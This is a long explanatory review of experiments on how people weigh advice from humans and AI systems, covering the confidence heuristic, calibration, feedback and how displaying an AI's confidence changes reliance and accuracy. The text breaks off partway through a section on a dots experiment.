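Early studies of advice from machines seemed to contradict each other. MIT's *How we really judge AI* recounts that an influential 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion" found people less forgiving of an AI's errors than of a human's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, then found in six experiments that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. This held for visual estimates and for forecasts of romantic attraction and the popularity of songs. Other researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the outcome expected the opposite.

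The two findings are compatible, because people can be more willing to listen to an algorithm at first and also quicker to abandon it after a mistake. The preference for algorithms also weakened when the alternative to the algorithm's estimate was people's own estimate rather than another person's. People in a pair face the same choice between their own estimate and their partner's, and egocentric discounting affects how they make it.

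Recent reviews of this research mostly examine when people prefer AI. MIT reports that Lu and seven co-authors combined 163 studies and concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer humans. The preference for AI was stronger in stated attitudes than in behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports a meta-analysis that found a strong preference for human advice among people who had to decide whether to follow it. Older results may not apply to current systems, though. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) argue in *Not all AI is created equal* that resistance to AI is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

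Experiments published in 2026 give little sign that people discount chatbots' advice more than human advice. Choi and colleagues randomly assigned participants a chatbot recommendation for either an aggressive or a cautious pension portfolio, and 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in people's final portfolios. About a fifth of participants changed nothing, and those who revised their portfolios typically moved about halfway to the recommendation. This resembles how people treat human advisers, although the study had no human adviser for comparison and used AI models from spring 2024. A pension choice has no single right answer, so 37% can't be called too little.

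People's opinion of an AI's advice is a poor guide to whether they will act on it. In Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, people made a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations didn't differ between the three groups.

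AI advisers had their clearest advantage in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which the adviser was either another participant or GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The AI got participants to agree 83% of the time, and the human advisers did so 65% of the time. The gap appeared in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. The experimenters called both "an advisor", but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it as an AI.

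The AI's success may have depended more on what it wrote than on whether people believed it was an AI. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages. About half of the people with a human adviser mistook that adviser for an AI, and this made no detectable difference to how often they agreed with the adviser. The human advisers were also at a disadvantage, because the experimenters told them which answer to defend, and on 48% of trials it wasn't the one they had chosen themselves.

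People can easily give too much weight to advice from an adviser this persuasive. After GPT-5 had been right four times in a row, people agreed with it on the fifth question 90% of the time, although the experiment had it defend the wrong answer in about half of those conversations.

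## Why confident advisers are believed, and when they stop being believed

People give advice too little weight on average, but they give it more when the adviser sounds sure. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, meaning that people treat a more confident adviser as a more accurate one. The heuristic can move an unsure doctor towards an AI's right answer or towards its wrong one, so its effect on joint accuracy depends on whether the adviser tends to be more confident when it is right.

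### Why the heuristic makes sense

*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the confidence heuristic with two friends choosing a restaurant. Ben knows nothing about either place, but Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred one. Ava will probably argue for that one more confidently than Ben could for either. He will get a better meal by going along with her, even if she never mentions her sister.

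The reasoning takes four steps, and each can fail:

1. One party knows more than the other about this particular case. If an adviser knows equally little about every case, confidence has nothing to reveal.
2. People feel surer when they know more. This fails on misleading questions, such as Koriat's one about the capital of Australia.
3. People say how sure they feel. A used-car dealer who promises that a car is "good for at least five more years" may know a lot about the car, but he wants to sell it. Bang's pairs had no such motive and still shifted their ratings towards each other's.
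4. The listener reads the confidence correctly. "Pretty sure" from a cautious person may mean more than "certain" from a brash one.

Suppose an adviser knows the topic of half the questions and gets 95% of those right, but guesses on the rest and gets 50% right. You get 75% right on both kinds. If the adviser says "I'm sure" only on the topics they know, you can follow them there and keep your own answers elsewhere, which makes you right 85% of the time. If the adviser says "I'm sure" every time and you believe it, your accuracy falls to the adviser's own 72.5%, slightly below the 75% you would get alone.

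In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* (Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues, 2026), 503 people judged whether news headlines were accurate. People were more likely to be right when they were confident in a specific judgment, but those who were confident in their abilities in general were more likely to be wrong. A listener should therefore respond to how an adviser's confidence changes from case to case and ignore a generally self-assured manner.

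### Evidence that people follow confidence

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one. They also thought he knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had been right more often.

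Pulford and colleagues cite an experiment by Van Swol and Sniezek that compared five possible influences on whether people used an expert's advice: the adviser's confidence, the adviser's accuracy, the person's trust in the adviser, whether the two already knew each other, and whether the person could set the adviser's pay. Only confidence predicted use of the advice when the researchers considered all five together. However, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that advisers in such studies expressed the confidence they actually felt, which often went with accuracy. People may therefore have been right to follow confident advisers.

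The experiments by Pulford and colleagues come closest to the situation of Ava and Ben. In the first, 28 pairs of students tried to identify a culprit among nine photographs. Each student had a police-style composite picture that the other couldn't see. On the test trials, one picture closely resembled the culprit and the other didn't closely resemble anybody, and the students took turns having the better likeness. They could talk for up to two minutes. Each earned 40p if both chose the culprit, 20p if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed.

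In a pilot study, people working alone chose the culprit 73% of the time with a good picture and 7% of the time with a poor one, so someone who had each kind half the time would be right on about 40% of trials. The pairs agreed on the culprit 61% of the time. In the second experiment, 41 pairs judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. They agreed on the right shape 86% of the time, compared with a pilot average of 72% (90.5% with strong evidence and 53% with weak evidence).

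The pairs did much better than either member would have done alone, even though nobody told them who had the better evidence. They achieved about three quarters of the gain they would have made by always following the better-informed member with shapes, and just under two thirds with faces.

Confidence may not fully explain who prevailed in these discussions. The researchers collected confidence ratings only after each discussion, and they never varied confidence separately from evidence. When judging faces, a student could also win the argument by describing details such as an earring or eyebrows. Students had less to argue about when judging the size of a shape, and the better-informed member prevailed more often on that task.

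In the third experiment, with 39 pairs, those who typed instant messages did as well as those who talked face to face, so tone of voice and facial expression weren't essential. Speaking first may have been one of the signals people used, since the member with strong evidence was the first to suggest an answer on 73% of trials. People who often suggested an answer first also got their way more often, and this was equally true when their evidence was weak. People with more dominant personalities were also more persuasive when their evidence was weak. Both results show how the third step can fail, since a person can speak first out of habit.

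### What an error costs a confident adviser

The calibration hypothesis holds that people believe confident advisers only until they can see whether the confidence is justified. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that witnesses lost more credibility for an error they had been confident about than for one they had been hesitant about.

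*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two experiments. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript. They found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted to doubts, but this reversed when the witness turned out to have put a thief's departure an hour and a half too early. In the second, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident and an unconfident witness. They believed the confident witness at first, but switched to the unconfident one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day.

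Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, argue that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about the particular speaker. They use good "calibration" to mean being confident when right and hesitant when wrong, which is closer to discrimination. The ability to use evidence about a speaker seems to develop with age. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six took account of confidence and accuracy, but only adults rated people lower when the two didn't match.

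A confident error should reduce trust in an adviser more than a hesitant one, because it is more surprising. Suppose you think that nine advisers in ten are well calibrated and the tenth is a bluffer who is right half the time, whatever confidence he states. If an adviser who was 95% sure turns out to be wrong, the chance that he is the bluffer rises from 10% to 53%. If he was 60% sure, it rises to 12%.

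Even so, the confident adviser in this example is still the better guide after one error. That adviser's next "95%" answer has a 71% chance of being right, compared with 59% for the hesitant adviser's next "60%" answer. After a second error, the confident adviser's figure drops to 54%, while the hesitant adviser's stays at 59%. People who turn against a confident witness after a single mistake either think bluffers are more common than in this example or are overreacting.

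Listeners make allowances for bad luck. In Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), *Speaker trustworthiness*, a confident speaker who turned out to be wrong regained trust if their evidence had been strong, as when a witness mistakes someone for an identical twin. A confident speaker who turned out to be right lost trust if their evidence had been weak. *Speaker trustworthiness* treats expressed confidence as a commitment that puts the speaker's reputation at risk. That risk gives speakers a reason to be honest about how sure they are, but only if listeners can find out who was wrong.

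### The role of feedback

Sah and colleagues reconcile the confidence heuristic with the calibration hypothesis by considering whether listeners could find out how accurate an adviser was. In their first study, 184 people estimated the weights of ten others from photographs showing only the head and shoulders, spreading their probabilities over 14 ten-pound intervals. They then saw which interval an adviser had chosen and how sure the adviser was, and revised their estimates. The researchers told them that the adviser had seen a full-body picture.

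Each participant got one of four fictional advisers. Two advisers averaged 95% confidence and two averaged 30%. In each pair, one adviser was right about the first five photographs and the other was wrong about all five, by 20 to 40 pounds. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. For the last five, every adviser gave correct advice without a confidence rating, and participants got no feedback.

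When participants rated the advisers' credibility from 1 to 5, confidence raised the accurate adviser's score from 3.67 to 4.00 but lowered the inaccurate adviser's from 2.84 to 2.23. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.84 if the adviser had been right and 0.54 if the adviser had been wrong, and the adviser's confidence made no reliable difference to that weight.

A weight of about a half is high for an adviser who has just been wrong five times in a row. The full-body picture probably raised it, since people had good reason to think the adviser knew more than they did. The measure may also overstate the weight, because this version ignores direction and counts a move away from the advice as a move towards it.

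The second study had 377 participants, who saw only five photographs. Some learned after each one how far off the adviser had been, some learned nothing, and some could buy this information for one lottery ticket per photograph, when the most they could win on a photograph was two. These were the average weights of advice in the two studies:

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser | Reliable difference? |
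|---|---|---|---|
| Free (first study) | 0.67 | 0.71 | No |
| Free (second study) | 0.72 | 0.63 | No |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes |

Without feedback, people adopted the confident adviser's estimate almost completely, whether it was right or wrong. Yet they rated confident advisers' credibility at 3.54, well below the 4.41 given by people who could see that their confident adviser was accurate. Asking people how much they trust an adviser may therefore underestimate how far they will follow the advice.

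People bought feedback less often when the adviser was confident (an average of 0.63 times out of five, compared with 1.58 for a hesitant adviser). This is reasonable if they already believe the confidence is honest, but it also makes an overconfident adviser, who does the most damage, the least likely to be found out. People who never bought feedback gave confident advice a weight of 0.83 and hesitant advice 0.42, while those who did buy it gave both about 0.68. Because people chose whether to buy feedback, the buyers may have been less impressed by confidence to begin with.

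Price and Stone's students also received feedback, yet they still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that the students had little chance of noticing his overconfidence. Both advisers always predicted the same direction for a stock and were right on 18 of 24 trials. The overconfident one stated a confidence 15 percentage points higher, for example 80% instead of 65%. Over 24 trials, luck typically moves an adviser's success rate by about 9 points, so an exaggeration of 15 is hard to spot. The students also had no money at stake. Because the two advisers gave the same answers, following the overconfident one wouldn't have made them less accurate. The choice would matter for someone who had to weigh the adviser's 80% against their own judgment.

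Some people don't take high confidence as a good sign, even when they have no track record to judge the adviser by. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who score well on a test of reflective thinking tend to see very confident forecasters as incompetent, unless the situation is predictable. They also found that forecasters seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. Varying confidence is a sensible sign to look for, since an adviser who always says 95% can't be distinguishing safer predictions from riskier ones. But it is easy to fake, because confidence that varies at random looks the same until someone checks the answers.

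### Judging an adviser by agreement

People who get no feedback can still compare advice with their own opinion. In *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) propose that people learn whom to trust by noticing who agrees with them, and that agreement counts for more when they feel sure of their own answer.

If two parties err independently, a person with accuracy a and an adviser with accuracy b will agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

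P(agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. This 8-point gap is hard to notice. On questions where the person is sure and is right 95% of the time, the agreement rates are 77% and 59%. A person who pays most attention to those questions can tell the advisers apart much sooner.

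In their first experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 people judge which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers. The advisers were right 80% or 60% of the time. All four said "I'm sure" equally often, but for two of them it always meant a right answer. People gave more weight to the more accurate advisers and to those whose confidence was informative, even if they never learned the right answers. With only 23 people who got feedback and 23 who didn't, the experiment can't rule out that feedback helps a little.

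Judging advisers by how often they agree with you fails when you and an adviser share errors. An adviser who makes the same mistakes as a 70% accurate person agrees with that person every time, and so looks perfect while adding nothing. An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees on only 62% of questions and looks worse. Someone who wrongly rejects an adviser's answer that Canberra is Australia's capital may also ignore that adviser on the next question.

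The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated advisers' accuracy from their agreement with the participant. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed with the participant on 80% of trials, including most of the participant's mistakes. Without feedback, people rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Both accuracy and agreement affected how much they used the advice, but agreement had the larger effect. Even people who were told after every trial whether their final answer was right somewhat favored advisers who agreed with them.

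In the third experiment, all three advisers were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant equally often overall. One agreed more when the participant was right and sure, and another agreed more when the participant was right but unsure. The second is more useful, since people need little support for answers they are already sure of. The 25 people who received feedback rated that adviser highest. The 23 who received no feedback rated the first adviser highest, although the difference between their ratings of the two was not reliable.

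### What to expect from an AI adviser

A doctor who learns months later whether a shadow was cancer is much like Sah and colleagues' participants without feedback. If she treats an AI as they treated a human adviser, she will shift her judgment almost all the way to the AI's answer when it reports 95% confidence, whatever its record. That helps joint accuracy only if the AI's 95% answers are more accurate than hers. An AI that reports 95% confidence on every scan is like the flat AI, and its confidence can't help her decide which scans to follow it on.

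Some of the signs people use to judge an adviser are less informative when the adviser is an AI. A person who suggests an answer first usually has better evidence, but a chatbot can answer at once whether or not it has any. A human adviser also risks their reputation by being confident and wrong. An AI faces no such risk in the conversation itself, so the listener has less reason to presume that its confidence is honest.

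Users who catch an AI in a confident error will probably trust it less on other subjects too, just as a witness's mistake about an earlier part of the day made their account of an accident less credible. With an AI, this loss of trust could easily be unwarranted. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was much more informative on some of Cacioli's subjects than on others, so a user who catches it in a confident error in chemistry may start to ignore it on law, where its confidence is worth considering.

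How often an AI agrees with its user is a poor substitute for a track record, because people and language models tend to make some of the same errors. An AI that often confirms what its user already believes will seem more competent than it is, and the user will then give its confidence more weight on questions where they are unsure.

A hospital could instead show doctors the AI's record at each level of confidence, and it should probably do so before they ask. In Sah and colleagues' second study, only 35% of people with a confident adviser ever paid to check. Similarly, a doctor who has to search for the AI's record may not bother when the AI sounds sure.

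## What showing an AI's confidence does to people's decisions

When a hospital displays "90%" beside an AI's diagnosis, doctors may follow the AI more often, but that doesn't guarantee that more of their final diagnoses will be right. In the example of the 100 lung scans, the doctor and the AI disagree on 30. If she follows the AI on 15 of those, the pair's accuracy can be anywhere from 65% to 85%, depending on which 15 she chooses. Researchers who record only how often people take the advice therefore can't tell whether the display helped or harmed accuracy.

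### Early experiments with confidence displays

In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), showing the AI's confidence affected which advice people trusted but didn't make their final answers more accurate. The 72 participants switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was high. The researchers' explanation for the lack of improvement is that people often got the same cases wrong that the AI was unsure about, so they gained little by deciding those cases themselves.

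Most early studies used an AI that was more accurate than the people it advised. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) also tested less accurate ones. They had 135 people each sort 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". For each photograph, people answered, saw an image classifier's advice, answered again and then learned the right answer. About half saw only the classifier's top answer. The others saw all 16 categories shaded in green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

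Each person worked with one of three classifiers. Showing the confidence had these effects:

| Classifier's accuracy | Odds of switching answers | Odds of a right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below people's | Up 56% | Down 23% |
| About the same as people's | Up 41% | No reliable change |
| Above people's | Down 30% | Up 14% |

For photographs that people would otherwise get right 70% of the time, these odds mean that accuracy falls by about 6 percentage points with the weakest classifier and rises by about 3 with the strongest. Accuracy was lower where people followed the advice more. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people who can't see an AI's confidence rely on their general impression of the AI, and so follow a good one even when its confidence is low. Even when people saw the weakest classifier's confidence, their final answers were more accurate on average than their first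 ones.

The weakest classifier also had the worst calibration, so its low accuracy may not be what made the display harmful. The shading also gave people more information than a confidence rating would, because it showed the classifier's second and third choices. Each group had only 20 to 24 people. The researchers adjusted for how distorted each photograph was but don't mention adjusting for differences between people, so a few unusually good or careless participants could have produced effects this small.

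Tejeda Lemus and colleagues called for experiments that vary accuracy and calibration separately. Later researchers have mostly done this by fixing the AI's accuracy and changing only its stated confidence. For example, Li and Steyvers did this in an experiment with coloured dots and found that better discrimination led to more accurate final answers.

### A display that raised accuracy

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, found that people followed an AI more when they saw its confidence, and were right more often. For each of 40 people, the 272 participants looked at facts such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether the person earned more than $80,000 a year. They learned after each decision whether they were right. The AI judged 32 of the 40 correctly.

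| What people saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and a notice that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

The notice about overall accuracy barely helped, probably because it was the same for every case and so couldn't show which answers to doubt. People who saw the AI's confidence averaged 33 right answers out of 40, one more than the AI, so they narrowly achieved complementarity.

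In a study by Behzad and colleagues, people who saw an AI's confidence along with its answers had about twice the odds of following it when it was right, compared with people who saw only the answers. Their odds of following it were about 40% lower when it was wrong with low confidence, and nearly three times as high when it was wrong with high confidence. These two effects cancelled out across all the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen the AI's eight mistakes so that four came with high confidence and four with low. The same display would help more with an AI that makes most of its mistakes at low confidence.

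The evidence that showing confidence affected whether people followed the AI's answers is stronger than the evidence that it improved their accuracy. The researchers recruited the group without an AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random, so a fairer comparison is between people who saw the AI's confidence and those who saw only its answers. The accuracy gap between those two groups is 3.5 points, about twice its standard error, so the evidence for a gain is borderline.

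### Confident mistakes and hesitant right answers

Confidence was misleading on only a few cases in Behzad and colleagues' experiment, but in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) made it misleading about as often as it was helpful. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They then saw an AI's answer with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could revise both their answer and rating.

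Fregosi and colleagues scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, which made it clearly more accurate than people in a pilot study, who averaged about 26%. On eight puzzles, which they call "calibrated", the AI expressed high confidence when it was right and slight confidence when it was wrong. On seven "miscalibrated" puzzles, it did the reverse. On the other five, it expressed moderate confidence.

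Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice on the calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4). The researchers also measured both kinds of reliance error as odds:

| AI's confidence | Odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice | Odds of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
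| Moderate | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Slight | 0.14 | 5.96 |

When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer gave it up roughly three times in ten if the AI expressed high confidence, and about one time in eight if it expressed slight confidence. Confidence had a larger effect on how people responded to good advice. People who had started with a wrong answer rejected the AI's right one about 35% of the time when its confidence was high and about 86% of the time when it was slight. Most first answers were wrong, so people also had many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. In this experiment, people probably lost more right answers when the AI expressed too little confidence than when it expressed too much.

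"Calibrated" is used unusually here, to mean something closer to discrimination. Every participant worked with the same AI on both kinds of puzzle, and its confidence was right about as often as it was misleading. The gap between 20 points and 2 therefore shows that people follow high confidence more than low confidence, whether or not they should. The study didn't test what happens when people work for a while with an AI whose confidence is reliable.

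Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the AI's confidence varied between puzzles, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles themselves. One sign of this is that people gave up right answers more readily when the AI was slightly confident than when it was moderately confident.

The AI's help probably didn't produce complementarity. If people started near the pilot's 26%, even a gain of 20 points on every puzzle would have left them below the 50% they could have reached by copying the AI.

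People rated the advice as slightly more useful on calibrated puzzles than on miscalibrated ones (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues think people may have sensed when the confidence was miscalibrated. The ratings varied much more with how confident the AI was, averaging 2.48 when its confidence was high and 1.87 when it was low.

### Miscalibration that people don't notice

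People could adjust for an AI's consistent overconfidence if they noticed it. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice when an AI's confidence doesn't match its accuracy, and whether telling them helps. In each of two experiments, 126 people identified whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and confidence. They practiced on 10 photographs and then judged 30 more. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

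In the first experiment, people never learned which answers were right. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. Most people in both groups thought their AI's confidence was about right. People trusted all three AIs about equally.

Their decisions still differed. People adopted the AI's advice 70% of the time when it was overconfident, 57% when it was well calibrated and 40% when it was underconfident. Li and colleagues also report a "misuse rate" for accepting wrong advice, which was 28% with the calibrated AI and 41% with the overconfident one. Their "disuse rate" for rejecting right advice was 73% with the calibrated AI and 83% with the underconfident one. These percentages can't all be shares of the same set of cases, because people who accepted 28% of wrong advice and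 27% of right advice couldn't have adopted 57% overall. The percentages are useful for comparing the groups but not as frequencies.

In the second experiment, the researchers told people before the practice round whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. During practice, people also learned after each photograph whether they had been right, and at the end how accurate the AI had been. About three quarters of people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but their accuracy hardly improved:

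| AI's average confidence | Gain in accuracy from the AI's help, without disclosure | Gain with disclosure and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

With the overconfident AI, disclosure lowered the misuse rate from 41% to 32%, close to the rate with the calibrated AI, but raised the disuse rate from 73% to 80%. People had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before.

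The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example was an AI that is 90% confident but right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average confidence of 80% would expect it to be right 60% of the time, slightly less often than the 65% that people managed on these photographs alone. But the wording can't explain why people with the underconfident AI rejected about as much good advice as before. They had read about an AI that is 70% confident and right 90% of the time, which should have made them follow the advice more, yet they too had come to trust the AI's answers less. People may see any mismatch between confidence and accuracy as a sign of a bad AI, rather than an error they can correct for.

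Miscalibration reduced the benefit of the AI's help without making it harmful. If each group started near 65% accuracy, people reached about 77% with the calibrated AI and about 72% with either miscalibrated AI, even without disclosure. All three groups' results are above the AI's own accuracy of 70%.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, where they found that better calibration barely changed what people did. In one task, 150 people saw a forecast of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance that the borrower would repay it. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Calibrating the model reduced its expected calibration error from about 9 points to 1 in the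 rain task and from about 6 to 1 in the loan task. But people trusted the calibrated and uncalibrated predictions equally, and their ratings followed the calibrated ones no more closely.

The choice of measure explains at least part of the difference. Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between people's ratings and the model's predictions. That correlation doesn't change if every rating shifts up or down by the same amount. Suppose a forecast always overstates the chance of rain by 10 points, and people cancel more picnics as a result. They are still more likely to cancel when the forecast is high than when it is low, so the correlation can stay the same even though they cancel too many.

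A further correction did make people's decisions follow the predictions more closely. It relies on prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices, which holds that they treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The standard formula is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability and w(p) the weight that people give it. With γ = 0.71, the value Nizri and colleagues took from a survey of Americans, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The researchers therefore displayed more extreme numbers, so that the probability people perceived would be closer to the calibrated one. In both tasks, ratings correlated more strongly with these numbers than with the plain calibrated ones. They don't report whether people's decisions became more accurate, so this is evidence about following only.

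### Quiz teams with two AI partners

In all these experiments, one person received advice from one AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. Each team had help from two AIs, chosen from 16 that outside participants had built from various language models. On one type of question, the players agreed on a first answer without help. They then saw each AI's answer, its confidence as a percentage and a short explanation, and gave a final answer.

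| Whose answer | Right |
|---|---|
| The players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

This is a large gain, and the teams did better than someone who always knew which of their AIs to trust. They also reached a right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither they nor the AIs had been right at first. The teams may have gained partly because experienced players can often recognise a right answer once somebody suggests it. The question writers had also designed the questions so that people and AIs would have different weaknesses.

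The teams made few reliance errors. When their first answer was wrong and an AI offered the right one, they failed to use it 3.9% of the time. When their first answer was right, they abandoned it for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. These rates are based on 998 and 666 cases, which add up to more than the 1,440 decisions the article reports, so the exact figures are uncertain, though both errors were clearly rare.

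Agreement mattered much more than the average rates suggest. When the players' first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it while the other gave the right answer, the players missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. When neither AI supported their wrong answer, they missed the right one only 2.0% of the time. The first figure comes from only 31 cases, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants also favoured advisers who agreed with them.

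When the two AIs gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with 45% when the AIs disagreed. Gor and colleagues also write that teams abandoned right answers more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on a wrong one, but their table lists no abandoned answers in 421 cases where the AIs agreed. The high rate, 12.9%, is for cases where an AI's answer conflicted with the players' right answer.

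Players seem to have almost never relied on the AIs' stated confidence. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons players gave for revising an answer. Players cited agreement between the AIs in about 55% of these decisions, their own knowledge in about 35%, and an AI's confidence in about 2%. When they did choose by confidence, they were right only slightly more than half the time.

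It often made sense for players to ignore the AIs' confidence, because each AI's builder had set it up differently. For one question, players had to name the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. They correctly answered nitrogen. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. Under the maximum-confidence rule, the players would have switched to carbon, but they kept nitrogen.

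The evidence that confidence was useless is thin, though. According to a more detailed table in the article, only about 11 of 682 decisions (1.6%) were based on confidence. Players probably also relied on it mainly for hard questions, when they had nothing better to go on. The recordings show only the reasons people said aloud, and a player who reads "93%" may take an answer more seriously without mentioning it.

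### What predicts whether people use an AI's confidence

People's confidence in their own answer is the best-supported predictor of whether they follow an AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions alone and then saw answers from an AI they knew had been right about 76% of the time. They adopted its answer in 82% of cases where they had felt least sure of their own, and in 36% where they had felt most sure. Seeing the AI's answers made them more accurate, but they got 49.8% right, far less than if they had copied it every time.

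When the quiz teams were confident in a wrong first answer, they missed an AI's right one 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% when they were unsure. The photograph sorters also switched less often when they were surer of their answer. None of these researchers changed people's confidence directly, so some of the effect could come from other differences between the questions.

These results concern whether people follow the AI. There is less evidence on whether people's confidence in their own answers affects how much attention they pay to the AI's confidence. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues come closest to testing this. Showing the best classifier's confidence made people switch less often, mainly when they were sure of their own answer, while showing the worst classifier's confidence made them switch more often however sure they were.

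The difficulty of a task is hard to separate from people's own confidence, because people are less sure on hard cases. In the photograph experiment, people switched more often as the pictures became more distorted. This shows that they rely more on an AI when a task is hard, but it doesn't show that they pay closer attention to its confidence.

The evidence on feedback is mixed. Sah and colleagues found that people stopped giving extra weight to a confident human adviser once they could see how accurate the adviser was. Li and colleagues tested an AI adviser but combined feedback with an explicit warning, so their results can't isolate the effect of feedback. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, people received feedback after every decision and still followed the AI's confident mistakes. The photograph sorters received feedback 192 times, and the weakest classifier's confidence still misled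 them. But when Li and Steyvers gave people an AI whose unusual confidence pattern they could learn only from experience, many learned it.

Feedback may fall short partly because people learn from it slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks, and people estimated it as they worked. They revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. They also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. If their estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. These estimates were the main influence on whether people relied on the AI. If people judge stated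 confidence in the same way, a doctor who finds that an AI's "90%" answers are right only 70% of the time may for a while treat them as if they were right 80% of the time.

The evidence on relative skill comes mainly from the three photograph classifiers. The least accurate one was also the worst calibrated, so its confidence might have done no harm if it had reflected the classifier's lower accuracy. Being good at quizzes didn't make a team good at using AI. One strong team rejected too much good advice and one weak team accepted too much bad advice, though nine teams are too few to establish a pattern.

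## Correcting for miscalibration: the listener learns or the model adjusts

If people misread an AI's confidence, they could learn to read it correctly, or the AI's designers could adjust the displayed numbers until people respond to them as they should. Learning requires no change to the AI, but it takes experience that some users, such as busy doctors, may never get. Users don't need that experience if designers adjust the numbers, but the confidence they see may then be false.

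### Fifty trials with a miscalibrated AI

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers had 200 people judge an AI's answers over 50 trials. On each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right, got immediate feedback, and earned a cent for each correct judgment. The colours were equally common, so only the AI's confidence could help participants judge its answers.

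The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each:

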